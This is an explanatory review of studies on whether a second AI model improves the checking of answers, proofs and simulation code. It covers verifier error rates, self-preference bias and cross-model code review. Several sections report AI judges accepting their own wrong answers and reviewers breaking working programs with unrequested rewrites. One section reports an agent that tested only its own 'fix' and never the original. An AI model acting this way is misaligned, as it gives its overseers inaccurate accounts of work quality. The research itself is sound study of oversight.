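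Lean cannot check whether a statement is the one its author meant to prove. For the final theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics. For intermediate statements, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents, which were copies of the same model, usually checked each other's wording before anyone began a proof, and this caught several false statements early.

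Proof checkers need scrutiny too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. Lean's logical definition of the function and its compiled code gave different results for the same input, and the security company used this contradiction to derive a short but worthless "proof" of the theorem. The bug, since fixed, was outside Lean's core, and listing the proof's assumptions revealed an extra one, that the compiler was correct. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it could not have used this bug.

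### What is left for a second model

These cases suggest that a second model adds less when a mechanical check can expose an error, because the first model can run the check and repair its own work. A second model is more likely to help with the assumptions, the interpretation of the problem and the choice of method. None of the studies here tests this directly by giving a single model and a mixed pair the same checks and comparing the errors that remain.

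Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. The Fermat project succeeded with one model and a strict checker. On Re4's Hilbert systems, GPT-4.1-mini also improved greatly without a second model when it could read its programs' true errors.

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) shows what mechanical checks miss. Its system, JutulGPT, uses GPT-5.2 to set up simulations of oil and water underground. The simulator finishes a run only if mass is conserved within a tolerance and its equation solver has converged, so completing a run is a much stricter test than not crashing.

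Lie and colleagues had JutulGPT build a reservoir model and write a technical report on it, then asked a new agent to rebuild the model from the report alone. Both versions ran to completion, but the water moved quite differently in each. The first program used the simulator's default setting, in which the fluids are compressible. The agent didn't treat this as a decision, so it left it out of both its log of assumptions and the report. The second agent had to choose and made the fluids incompressible. Both models were physically valid, and no conservation check could have shown which one the user wanted.

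In another task, the agent reversed the meaning of a technical term in its working notes. Water displaces oil "favourably" when it flows less easily than the oil, but the agent labelled the case with thinner water as favourable. Its later explanation was correct, but the simulator would have run with either label.

This supports the idea that the remaining errors concern assumptions and interpretation. It doesn't show that a different model is needed to find them, since a fresh session of GPT-5.2 revealed the hidden default.

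The first half of the argument also has a weakness, because a model that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistakes in both, as in the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues. A second model would help with checkable errors too if its tests did not repeat those mistakes.

A second model could also write its own solver for comparison. According to the documentation of Nalu, a fluid flow simulator, comparing two codes is not rigorous verification, because the other code has errors of its own. If the two solutions differ by more than their numerical errors, at least one program is wrong or the models understood the problem differently. Even if the solutions agree, both models may have made the same mistake.

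## Accepting or rejecting answers with a model from another family

The simplest way to use a second model as a check is to ask it whether an answer is correct. One model, the solver, produces an answer, and another, the verifier, reads the problem and the answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". In this method, called rejection sampling, the solver tries again until the verifier accepts an answer. It leaves out most of what Re4's Reviewer does, since the verifier writes no comments and the solver doesn't revise its answers. But the verifier's contribution is easy to measure, and researchers have tried this method with far more pairs of models than they have any pipeline for scientific code.

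### Two error rates and the verifier gain

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a is the solver's accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are correct, or *precision*, is

precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

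The *verifier gain* is the precision minus a.

Suppose the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right. A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones lets through 54 correct and 20 wrong answers, so 73% of the accepted answers are correct. The table compares this verifier with three others.

| Accepts correct answers (TPR) | Accepts wrong answers (FPR) | Accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain | Attempts per accepted answer |
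|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 73% | 13 points | 1.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 15 points | 1.3 |
| 90% | 20% | 87% | 27 points | 1.6 |
| 45% | 10% | 87% | 27 points | 3.2 |

Recognising every correct answer adds only 2 points to the first verifier's gain, while cutting the false positive rate from 50% to 20% doubles the gain. The last verifier accepts half as many correct answers and half as many wrong ones as the third, so it needs twice as many attempts to reach the same precision. Precision depends on the ratio TPR/FPR, the *likelihood ratio*, which multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. A different model improves accuracy only if it accepts fewer wrong answers without rejecting correct ones in the same proportion.

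A low false positive rate alone is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. *When Verification Fails* (2026) attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance to plausible false claims to a general tendency to reject claims, not to better reasoning. Measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, lists a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If the solver were right 60% of the time, 79% of the answers accepted at those rates would be correct. A model trained to score mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, in a test that used artificially corrupted answers as the wrong ones.

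The formula also assumes that the solver can succeed on a later attempt at a problem it has failed. If the solver's 60% accuracy means that it always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, sampling again can't help with those 40, and a verifier with a 20% false positive rate will accept a wrong answer within ten attempts 89% of the time. The final accuracy stays at 60% instead of rising to 87%. The verifier would still be useful if the system could decline to answer, because 87% of the first attempts it accepts are correct. Verifier gain is an upper limit on what resampling can achieve, and resampling comes closest to that limit when the solver sometimes succeeds on the problems it usually fails.

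### Self, same-family and cross-family pairs

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced verifier gain and used it to compare verifiers. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science questions. Their main analysis used 21 models further trained to follow instructions or reason. In each pair, the verifier was the solver itself, another model from its family, or a model from a different family. Every verifier reasoned in text before giving its verdict.

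They first checked the measure with 144 pairs of smaller models, giving each solver up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more when the solver actually resampled, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

Verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another family. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two strongest families, self-verification added almost nothing and same-family verification added a little. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

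Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, although one developer made both. All four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so 17 of the 21 models are Qwen models or derived from them. Many "cross-family" pairs are therefore related, and unrelated pairs might show a larger advantage.

Some of the cross-family advantage may, however, come from weaker solvers. Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over all the solvers in a category, so moving from self-verification to cross-family verification changes the solvers as well as their relationship to the verifier. A solver with 90% accuracy can gain at most 10 points, while one with 50% accuracy can gain up to 50, so a strong model has more room to raise accuracy when it verifies weaker models than when it verifies itself. Weaker models' mistakes are also easier to spot. *Variation in Verification*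 (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers, and found that verifiers were far less likely to reject wrong answers from strong solvers.

A second analysis by Lu and colleagues avoids much of this problem. To measure similarity, they took the average log-likelihood per token that each verifier assigned to each solver's solutions and subtracted the solver's average over all verifiers, so the result mostly compares different verifiers of the same solver. Across families, a log-likelihood higher by 0.1 went with a false positive rate about 4.6 percentage points higher and a verifier gain about 1.8 points smaller (slopes of 0.459 and −0.183). Within families, the false positive rate rose about half as steeply and the gain hardly changed. Comparing the solutions' meaning with a text-embedding model led to the same conclusion.

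These slopes are the clearest effect sizes in the study, and they support choosing a dissimilar verifier. But they are correlations, and the analysis does not control for the verifier's strength. A verifier that assigns high probability to most text might also be lenient for other reasons.

### Changing only the verifier

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared different checkers on the same answers. Small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters solved each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and marked each solution as sound or flawed. A fixed rule then selected either an answer marked sound or the majority answer. The checker was either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters. Both checkers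 used the same prompt and rule.

| Change in accuracy from majority voting (points) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | JEEBench (university entrance exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver checks its own answers | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks with the same prompt | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b judges freely | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

Changing the checker turned a loss into a gain on all three benchmarks, although the loss on JEEBench could be noise. The reason is the difference in likelihood ratios. Overturning a three-to-one majority on GSM8K requires a ratio above 32, because an answer with three votes is correct 78% of the time and an answer with one vote only 10%. The self-checkers' "sound" verdict had a ratio of 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, which is only enough to break a tie. The ratios of gpt-oss-120b ranged from 12 to 49.

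The self-checkers often looked at the right evidence and misread it. In one problem, each mowing of a lawn after the first four earned $4. The solver quoted that condition word for word while checking, then approved a solution that counted payment for every mowing.

But gpt-oss-120b is about ten to thirty times as large as the solvers and was trained to reason at length. Agrawal and colleagues can't tell whether its family, its size or its training made the difference, and they plan to vary the checker's size within one family. They also didn't measure how many of the original problems gpt-oss-120b would solve alone. If it solves more than the combination does, it would be better used as the solver than as the checker.

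A stronger verifier can by itself lower the false positive rate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models accepted flawed proofs about 13 percentage points more often than frontier models, while the rates at which the two groups rejected sound proofs differed by only about 1 point. But a stronger verifier doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that when the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o improved the results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

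### Do models favour their own mistakes?

If models tend to accept their own mistakes, a different model would help as a verifier even if it were no stronger. Early evidence came from writing tasks. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 preferred their own summaries to others that human readers rated equally good. The better a model could recognise its own text, the stronger its preference. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation. The judge models they tested gave higher marks than people did to text the models found predictable, whether or not they had written it. If so, a model from the same family might share the bias, because it finds similar text predictable. This explanation fits the correlation with log-likelihood that Lu and colleagues found.

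It is hard to distinguish bias from a difference in taste when models judge summaries, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used problems with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. Strong models usually preferred their own answers because those answers were right, but they also tended to prefer them when they were wrong. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and another model's was correct, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own 86% of the time. Models did this less when they reasoned at length before judging.

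Even that figure does not show that the model prefers its own work, because a judge that failed to solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whichever model wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges voted for the replacement nearly as often as for their own answer. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control.

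The remainder varied by model and task. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong answers 20 points more support than other models' wrong answers, though it had only 20 such cases. The Llama models showed no excess. On short Python programs, the excess ranged from zero to about 10 points across 11 models. These results weaken the case for using a verifier of similar strength from another family. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it, an equally able model from another family may well accept it too.

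*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with a design closer to rejection sampling. Six small models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged every wrong answer in a separate session, without knowing which model had written it. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own mistakes, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A verifier that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

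In a balanced test, models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. They also accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often, which offsets part of the harm. Suppose a different model accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Adding these differences, a model checking its own answers would accept about 90% of correct answers and 68% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) would be 71% with the different model and 67% with self-verification. By this estimate, using a different model raises precision by about 4 points, a smaller effect than the odds ratios might suggest.

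The two studies' results probably differ because the judge had a different task in each. In Roytburg and colleagues' study it chose between two answers, so in these cases it always saw a better alternative to the wrong one. In Jin and colleagues' test it saw one answer and could check it only against its own understanding of the image. A verifier in rejection sampling also has only its own understanding of the problem to check an answer against. But Jin and colleagues used small models and a task that depended on reading images, so the size of the effect may not apply to programs.

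Jin and colleagues also tested whether a model does better if it solves the problem again without seeing its first answer. In 79% of the cases that began with a wrong answer, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Starting a fresh session of the same model therefore usually doesn't remove the misunderstanding. A narrower check worked better. The model named the visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, and a fresh session examined only that detail. This lowered the false positive rate by 14.6 points compared with the best method that did not rely on the proposed answer, without using a second model.

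### When solving already includes checking

Lu and colleagues propose that strong models gain so little from verifying themselves partly because they already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "reconsider" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Another check by the same model may therefore find little new.

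Comparing models before and after training in reasoning gives a similar result. The training raised Qwen3's average accuracy as a solver by 35.4% and Qwen2.5's by 8.2%. Both families then gained less from verifying themselves and accepted more of their own wrong answers, but they became better verifiers of other families. This is consistent with the explanation, but a model that solves more problems also has less room to gain, and its remaining mistakes are harder to find. The phrases also don't show how well a model checked its answer, since it may write "wait" and then confirm its mistake.

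The same idea helps to interpret *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models reviewed their answers and tried again without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because the request for a review often led it to abandon a correct answer for another plausible option. Rewording the request did not prevent the losses in the models tested this way.

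Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues showed that two of them used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With those answers, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without them, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. The model had trouble judging whether an answer needed correction. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) similarly reported that models could correct an error once they knew where it was.

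The outputs of Qwen3 suggest that later models can correct themselves within a single long answer, and longer reasoning makes their verdicts less biased. But asking the same model for a separate verdict afterwards still works poorly. Liu (2026) tested this in *LLMs as a Jury* with Qwen3-235B, a model more than three times the size of the largest in Lu and colleagues' study. The model scored 12 of its own solutions to each problem. Choosing the highest-scoring solution was less accurate than majority voting on five of seven benchmarks, equal on one and 0.1 points better on the other. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, majority voting was 36.7% accurate and self-scoring 30.0%.

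CodePDE's success at repairing its own crashes is consistent with all of this, because the model did not have to rely on its own reasoning to tell whether a program had failed.

### From short answers to simulation programs

The task closest to scientific computing in Lu and colleagues' study is multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of small whole numbers. Gains were low on this task, as they were on science questions and general knowledge, and higher on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues explain that a completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a matrix product means doing the multiplication again.

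A program can test whether C is the product of A and B without computing the full product, by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 48 multiplications instead of 64, and the saving is much larger for large matrices. A single test can miss an error, but repeating it a few times with new random vectors makes that unlikely. The verifiers in the study could not run code, so they would have had to carry out even this test in text. The low gain on this task therefore doesn't show that numerical work is hard to verify with the right tools.

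Science questions may be a better guide to the parts of scientific computing that tools can't check. Checking an answer to a science question requires much the same knowledge as answering it, and the same is true of checking whether a boundary condition suits the physics or whether a fluid should be modeled as compressible. A model from another family would help if it has knowledge that the first model lacks, but a stronger model from the same family might have it too.

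A verifier with access to tools may not use them independently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges assessed solutions to grid puzzles and programming problems. For 89% to 100% of the wrong puzzle answers they accepted, the judges had adopted the solver's rule and repeated its examples without applying the rule to the case that mattered. For 35% to 70% of the wrong programs they accepted, they had run only the test cases that other models had supplied. If those tests share a mistake with the program, as in the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, they will also pass when a verifier from another family runs them.

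When a verifier judges a simulation program incorrect, rejection sampling also discards the parts that worked, and the next attempt starts from scratch. A Reviewer's comments let the Programmer keep those parts, so a small gain from a verifier doesn't rule out a larger one from written review.

Still, the formula can be used to estimate how much a verifier could help after the interpreter has removed the programs that crash. About 45% of the Firedrake programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro that ran in PDEAgent-Bench were good, excluding those that were accurate but too slow. If a verifier accepted 90% of the good programs and half of the inaccurate ones, the share of good programs among those it accepted would rise to 59%. If it accepted only a fifth of the inaccurate ones, the share would rise to 78%. These acceptance rates are assumptions, because Lu and colleagues tested no simulation programs.

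## Reviewing code with a different model

A code review lists the defects in finished code, which a verifier's verdict does not, and models can often fix defects that they failed to notice. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, gave eleven models 212 programming tasks from real projects in which the human developer's original solution had a defect that was discovered only later. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When the prompt described the defect, they fixed it 91.2% of the time. Popular code-review instructions did not raise the 14.8% figure. A second model might notice defects that the first overlooks, but the study did not test this.

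A reviewer can miss a real defect or report one that doesn't exist. *Recall* is the share of the real defects that it finds. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are real (in the formula for verifier gain, the same word referred to accepted answers). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program has five defects and a reviewer reports six defects, two of which are real. Precision is 33%, recall is 40% and F1 is 36%. A reviewer that reports every possible defect has low precision, and one that reports only one obvious defect has low recall, so neither gets a high F1.

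### A fresh session and a different model

Re4's separate chat histories keep its Reviewer from seeing how the code was written, whichever model fills the role. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe using a different model family as a second kind of independence. A fresh session keeps the reviewer from checking the work against the writer's diagnosis, but it does not remove blind spots that models in the same family share.

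When a GPT model reviews a program from a long conversation with Claude, it is both a different model and one working without that conversation in its context. To isolate the effect of changing models, its review should be compared with one from a fresh session of Claude.

Reviewing code in a fresh session may help. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that when the prompt presented code changes as the model's own work, models rated them as more correct and approved more insecure ones, especially if the change appeared in the model's previous turn. Tae-Eun Song proposed fresh-session review in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) and reported that it found errors better than same-session review. Song's later experiment casts doubt on that advantage and also tests whether a different model does better than a fresh session.

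### An experiment with 150 planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The study tested ten review conditions. Four used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, and six used one of three outside models, with or without the request that had produced the work. Each condition covered all 30 pieces three times, for 900 sessions in total.

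The table omits 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 sessions whose records Song could not confirm as genuine model output. The figures are averages over sessions, so the F1 scores can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Reviewer | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
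| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original session | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, original session, second review | yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

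GPT-5.4 scored 3.7 points higher than a fresh session of Claude that saw only the work, and the fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than Claude in the original session. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fresh session differed significantly only from a second review in the original session, which mostly added false alarms.

The lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The strongest and weakest outside reviewers differed by 8.3 points, so using a different model did not by itself guarantee a good reviewer.

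### Why two different reviewers found more

Two reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors. In the first run without the request, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found the same 35, and adding the two totals counts those twice, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude found 64 between them, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 points was significant, and it is the best evidence in the study for adding a different model.

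However, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so much of the mixed pair's advantage could come from replacing one Claude review with a better one. On the 29 pieces where all the sessions succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This is a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to +10), so the mixed pair may have no advantage over two reviews by the stronger model.

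The two models also found more of the same errors than chance would predict. If their successes were unrelated, they would have had about 24 errors in common (56 × 64 / 150) instead of 35, and together they would have found 96 instead of 85. Still, they overlapped less than repeated sessions of one model did. Of all the errors that either of two fresh Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. The overlap was 46% for Claude paired with GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

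### Code and documents gave opposite results

The averages combine opposite results for documents and code. On documents, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions, and the best scored 42.1% against 24.5% for Claude in a fresh session. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, at 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% with the same prompt as Claude.

Claude's lead on code came from precision. GPT-5.4 with the request had slightly higher recall (40.0% against 36.7%), but only 35.6% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 46.9% of Claude's. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand its structure better. The difference could also be noise, since there were only ten modules and these figures have no error bars. But for scientific computing, the code result matters more than the average, and it doesn't support using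 an outside reviewer alone.

The experiment's most important limit is that Claude planted the errors deliberately. People use a second model mainly because the first may miss mistakes it made unintentionally. The experiment measures how well models find planted errors in Claude's writing, so it doesn't show how well they would find Claude's unintentional ones.

One model wrote everything, and each outside reviewer differed from it in both ability and origin, so the results can't separate the effect of ability from that of origin. A program matched findings to errors by line number and keywords, and a finding that named the right line could count even if it described the wrong problem. The program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. Song also tried the two-review comparison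 on public data from an older benchmark, where the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews. That difference could easily be chance.

### Swapping the writer and the reviewer

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of pairings missing from Re4, in which each model reviews both its own work and the other's. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft in a new call, couldn't run any code, and returned a final program. Hidden tests then determined whether that program was correct.

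| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Whether cross-model review helped depended on which model reviewed which. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18 points, compared with 13 points for GPT-5.5's own review (second row). GPT-5.5's review, however, lowered Claude's pass rate by almost 9 points (first row).

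Using a different model as reviewer brought no benefit when averaged over both directions. After same-model review, 204 of 232 programs passed (88%), compared with 200 (86%) after cross-model review. Which model did the reviewing mattered more, since 91% of programs passed after Claude's review and 84% after GPT-5.5's. No reviewed combination beat Claude alone, which cost $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 for GPT-5.5 reviewed by Claude.

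*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different task. Three agents scored their own and each other's research papers, and differences in the agents' strictness outweighed any tendency to favour their own work.

The contest problems are short, and the test used only one pair of models. At least one of the "fixes" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading a solution. A reviewer that could run the code, as it could in most scientific pipelines, might break fewer correct drafts.

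### Evidence from working software teams

Data from real projects are more favourable to cross-model review, though less well controlled. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) tested the same two models as Xiang and colleagues on 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), half written with Claude Code and half with OpenAI's Codex. In each half, the model that hadn't written the code found a larger share of the serious bugs than the model that had. These bugs were natural mistakes, unlike Song's planted errors.

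Caridad proposes that models overlook the kinds of bugs they tend to write. Missing or wrong behaviour made up 35% of the bugs in Claude's changes and 24% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 was better than Claude at finding these bugs (69% against 63%). But across all eight bug categories, the difference in mix would change one reviewer's lead over the other by only about one percentage point.

The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms each model raised. That matters because GPT-5.5 at first posted one or two comments per review, while Claude posted seven or eight. GPT-5.5's recall recovered when Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments. Caridad also works for Greptile, which sells code review and has since built a feature that assigns each change to a reviewing model that didn't write it.

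Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 154 confirmed defects in 18 pieces of work from one software team. One provider's models found 33.6% of the defects on average, and two providers' models together found 57.1%. These figures exaggerate the value of a second provider. Both percentages are out of all 154 defects, but each piece had only two to four reviewers, so a second provider often adds defects from work that the first never reviewed. The team also never had the same model review the same code twice, so some of the gain may come from reviewing the code a second time.

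In the code review system of DoorDash, the delivery company, a "scout" model flags suspicious parts of a change and a reviewer model investigates them. DoorDash compared different scouts while keeping the reviewer the same. On 105 past changes, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer, the F1 score (weighted by severity) was 66.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scout, 58.9% with Kimi K2.6 and 46.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, a GPT-5.5 scout gave 32.6% and Cursor's Composer 2.5 gave 32.2%. Mixing model families therefore had no consistent advantage. The best system was mixed, with Kimi K2.6 as scout and Claude Fable 5 as reviewer (75.3%), but DoorDash reported no results for a Claude scout with that reviewer.

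A newer model or a better prompt may be a simpler way to improve review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a human-confirmed bug. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Prompting the reviewer to explore the code more widely improved detection by 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

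### GitHub's cross-family reviewer

In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When a Claude model did the work, GPT-5.4 reviewed it.

According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer can read the code but not edit it, and the working model decides what to do with the comments. The reviewer sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and has instructions to ignore style. The working model can call the reviewer after it plans a change, during complicated work, after it writes tests, or when it gets stuck. GitHub expects the largest benefit from reviewing plans, a task that no role in Re4 performs.

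GitHub tested the combination on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. It scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and normally took 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

The first figure sounds larger than the other two because it is a share of the gap between Sonnet's and Opus's scores. If Sonnet solved 40% of the tasks and Opus 44%, closing 74.7% of the gap would raise Sonnet's score to 43%. GitHub did not give the actual scores in its announcement.

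It did give examples of what the reviewer caught. One was a loop that overwrote the same dictionary entry on each iteration, which dropped three of four categories from every search. This bug produced no error message, much like a solver that runs and returns a wrong answer. Another was a scheduler that would have started and exited immediately without running any jobs.

GitHub reported no test with a reviewer from Sonnet's own family. A review by a fresh session of Sonnet would have shown how much of the gain came from a second look, and a review by Opus would have shown whether a stronger model from the same family does as well as GPT-5.4. GitHub also did not report GPT-5.4's score without Sonnet, so the combination might be worse than GPT-5.4 alone.

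In May 2026 GitHub extended Rubber Duck so that a Claude model could review a GPT model's work, and began to offer GPT-5.5 as the reviewer for Claude. It published no new measurements with the update, and no independent test of Rubber Duck seems to have appeared since. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude Opus 4.7's work lowered accuracy in the test by Xiang and colleagues, where the reviewer always wrote the final program. Rubber Duck may avoid that loss because it only advises.

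AI products already review many code changes written by other AI products. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 45,269 agent-written changes that another company's or team's AI product had reviewed, and 208,145 that the same product had reviewed. They measured comments and speed, not accuracy, and a different product may run on the same underlying model.

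### The cost of false alarms

False alarms take time to investigate. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its reward program for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In an automatic pipeline, a false alarm can also damage correct code. For example, Re4's Programmer must follow the Reviewer's recommendations, so it may break a solver that was already correct.

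Xiang and colleagues counted how often review broke working programs. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failed programs but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. In one case it replaced a working method for computing a moving median with a new one that failed the tests. Each model broke the other's working programs about twice as often as its own (12% against 7% for GPT-5.5, and 6% against 3% for Claude). A reviewer may be more inclined to rewrite code that it would have written differently, but the counts are small and the two sets of programs differ. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change.

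Reviewers also reject correct code when they give only a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It could run code and did so in 171 sessions, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own "fix" and ran only that, so it never tested the original.

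The same study compared weaker and stronger models from the same vendors. In both pairs, the stronger model rejected fewer correct programs (3.8% against 18.6%, and 9.4% against 18.4%). Using a stronger reviewer may therefore reduce false alarms more than using one from another family.

One kind of false alarm is more specific to mixing models. A model's training text ends at some date and may not cover functions that developers added later. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) describes how models writing code keep using outdated functions as a result. In review, the same gap can lead a model to report that a newer feature doesn't exist. If the Programmer's training text is more recent than the Reviewer's, the Reviewer may tell the Programmer to replace a valid function with an old one.

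Song found that 187 of 1,995 cross-model false alarms seemed to come from the reviewer's own outdated or different knowledge. In 136 of these, or about 7% of all the false alarms, the false alarm was a claim that a real feature or tool did not exist. Most of the false alarms therefore had other causes. Song identified the cases by keywords and did not check the classification by hand.

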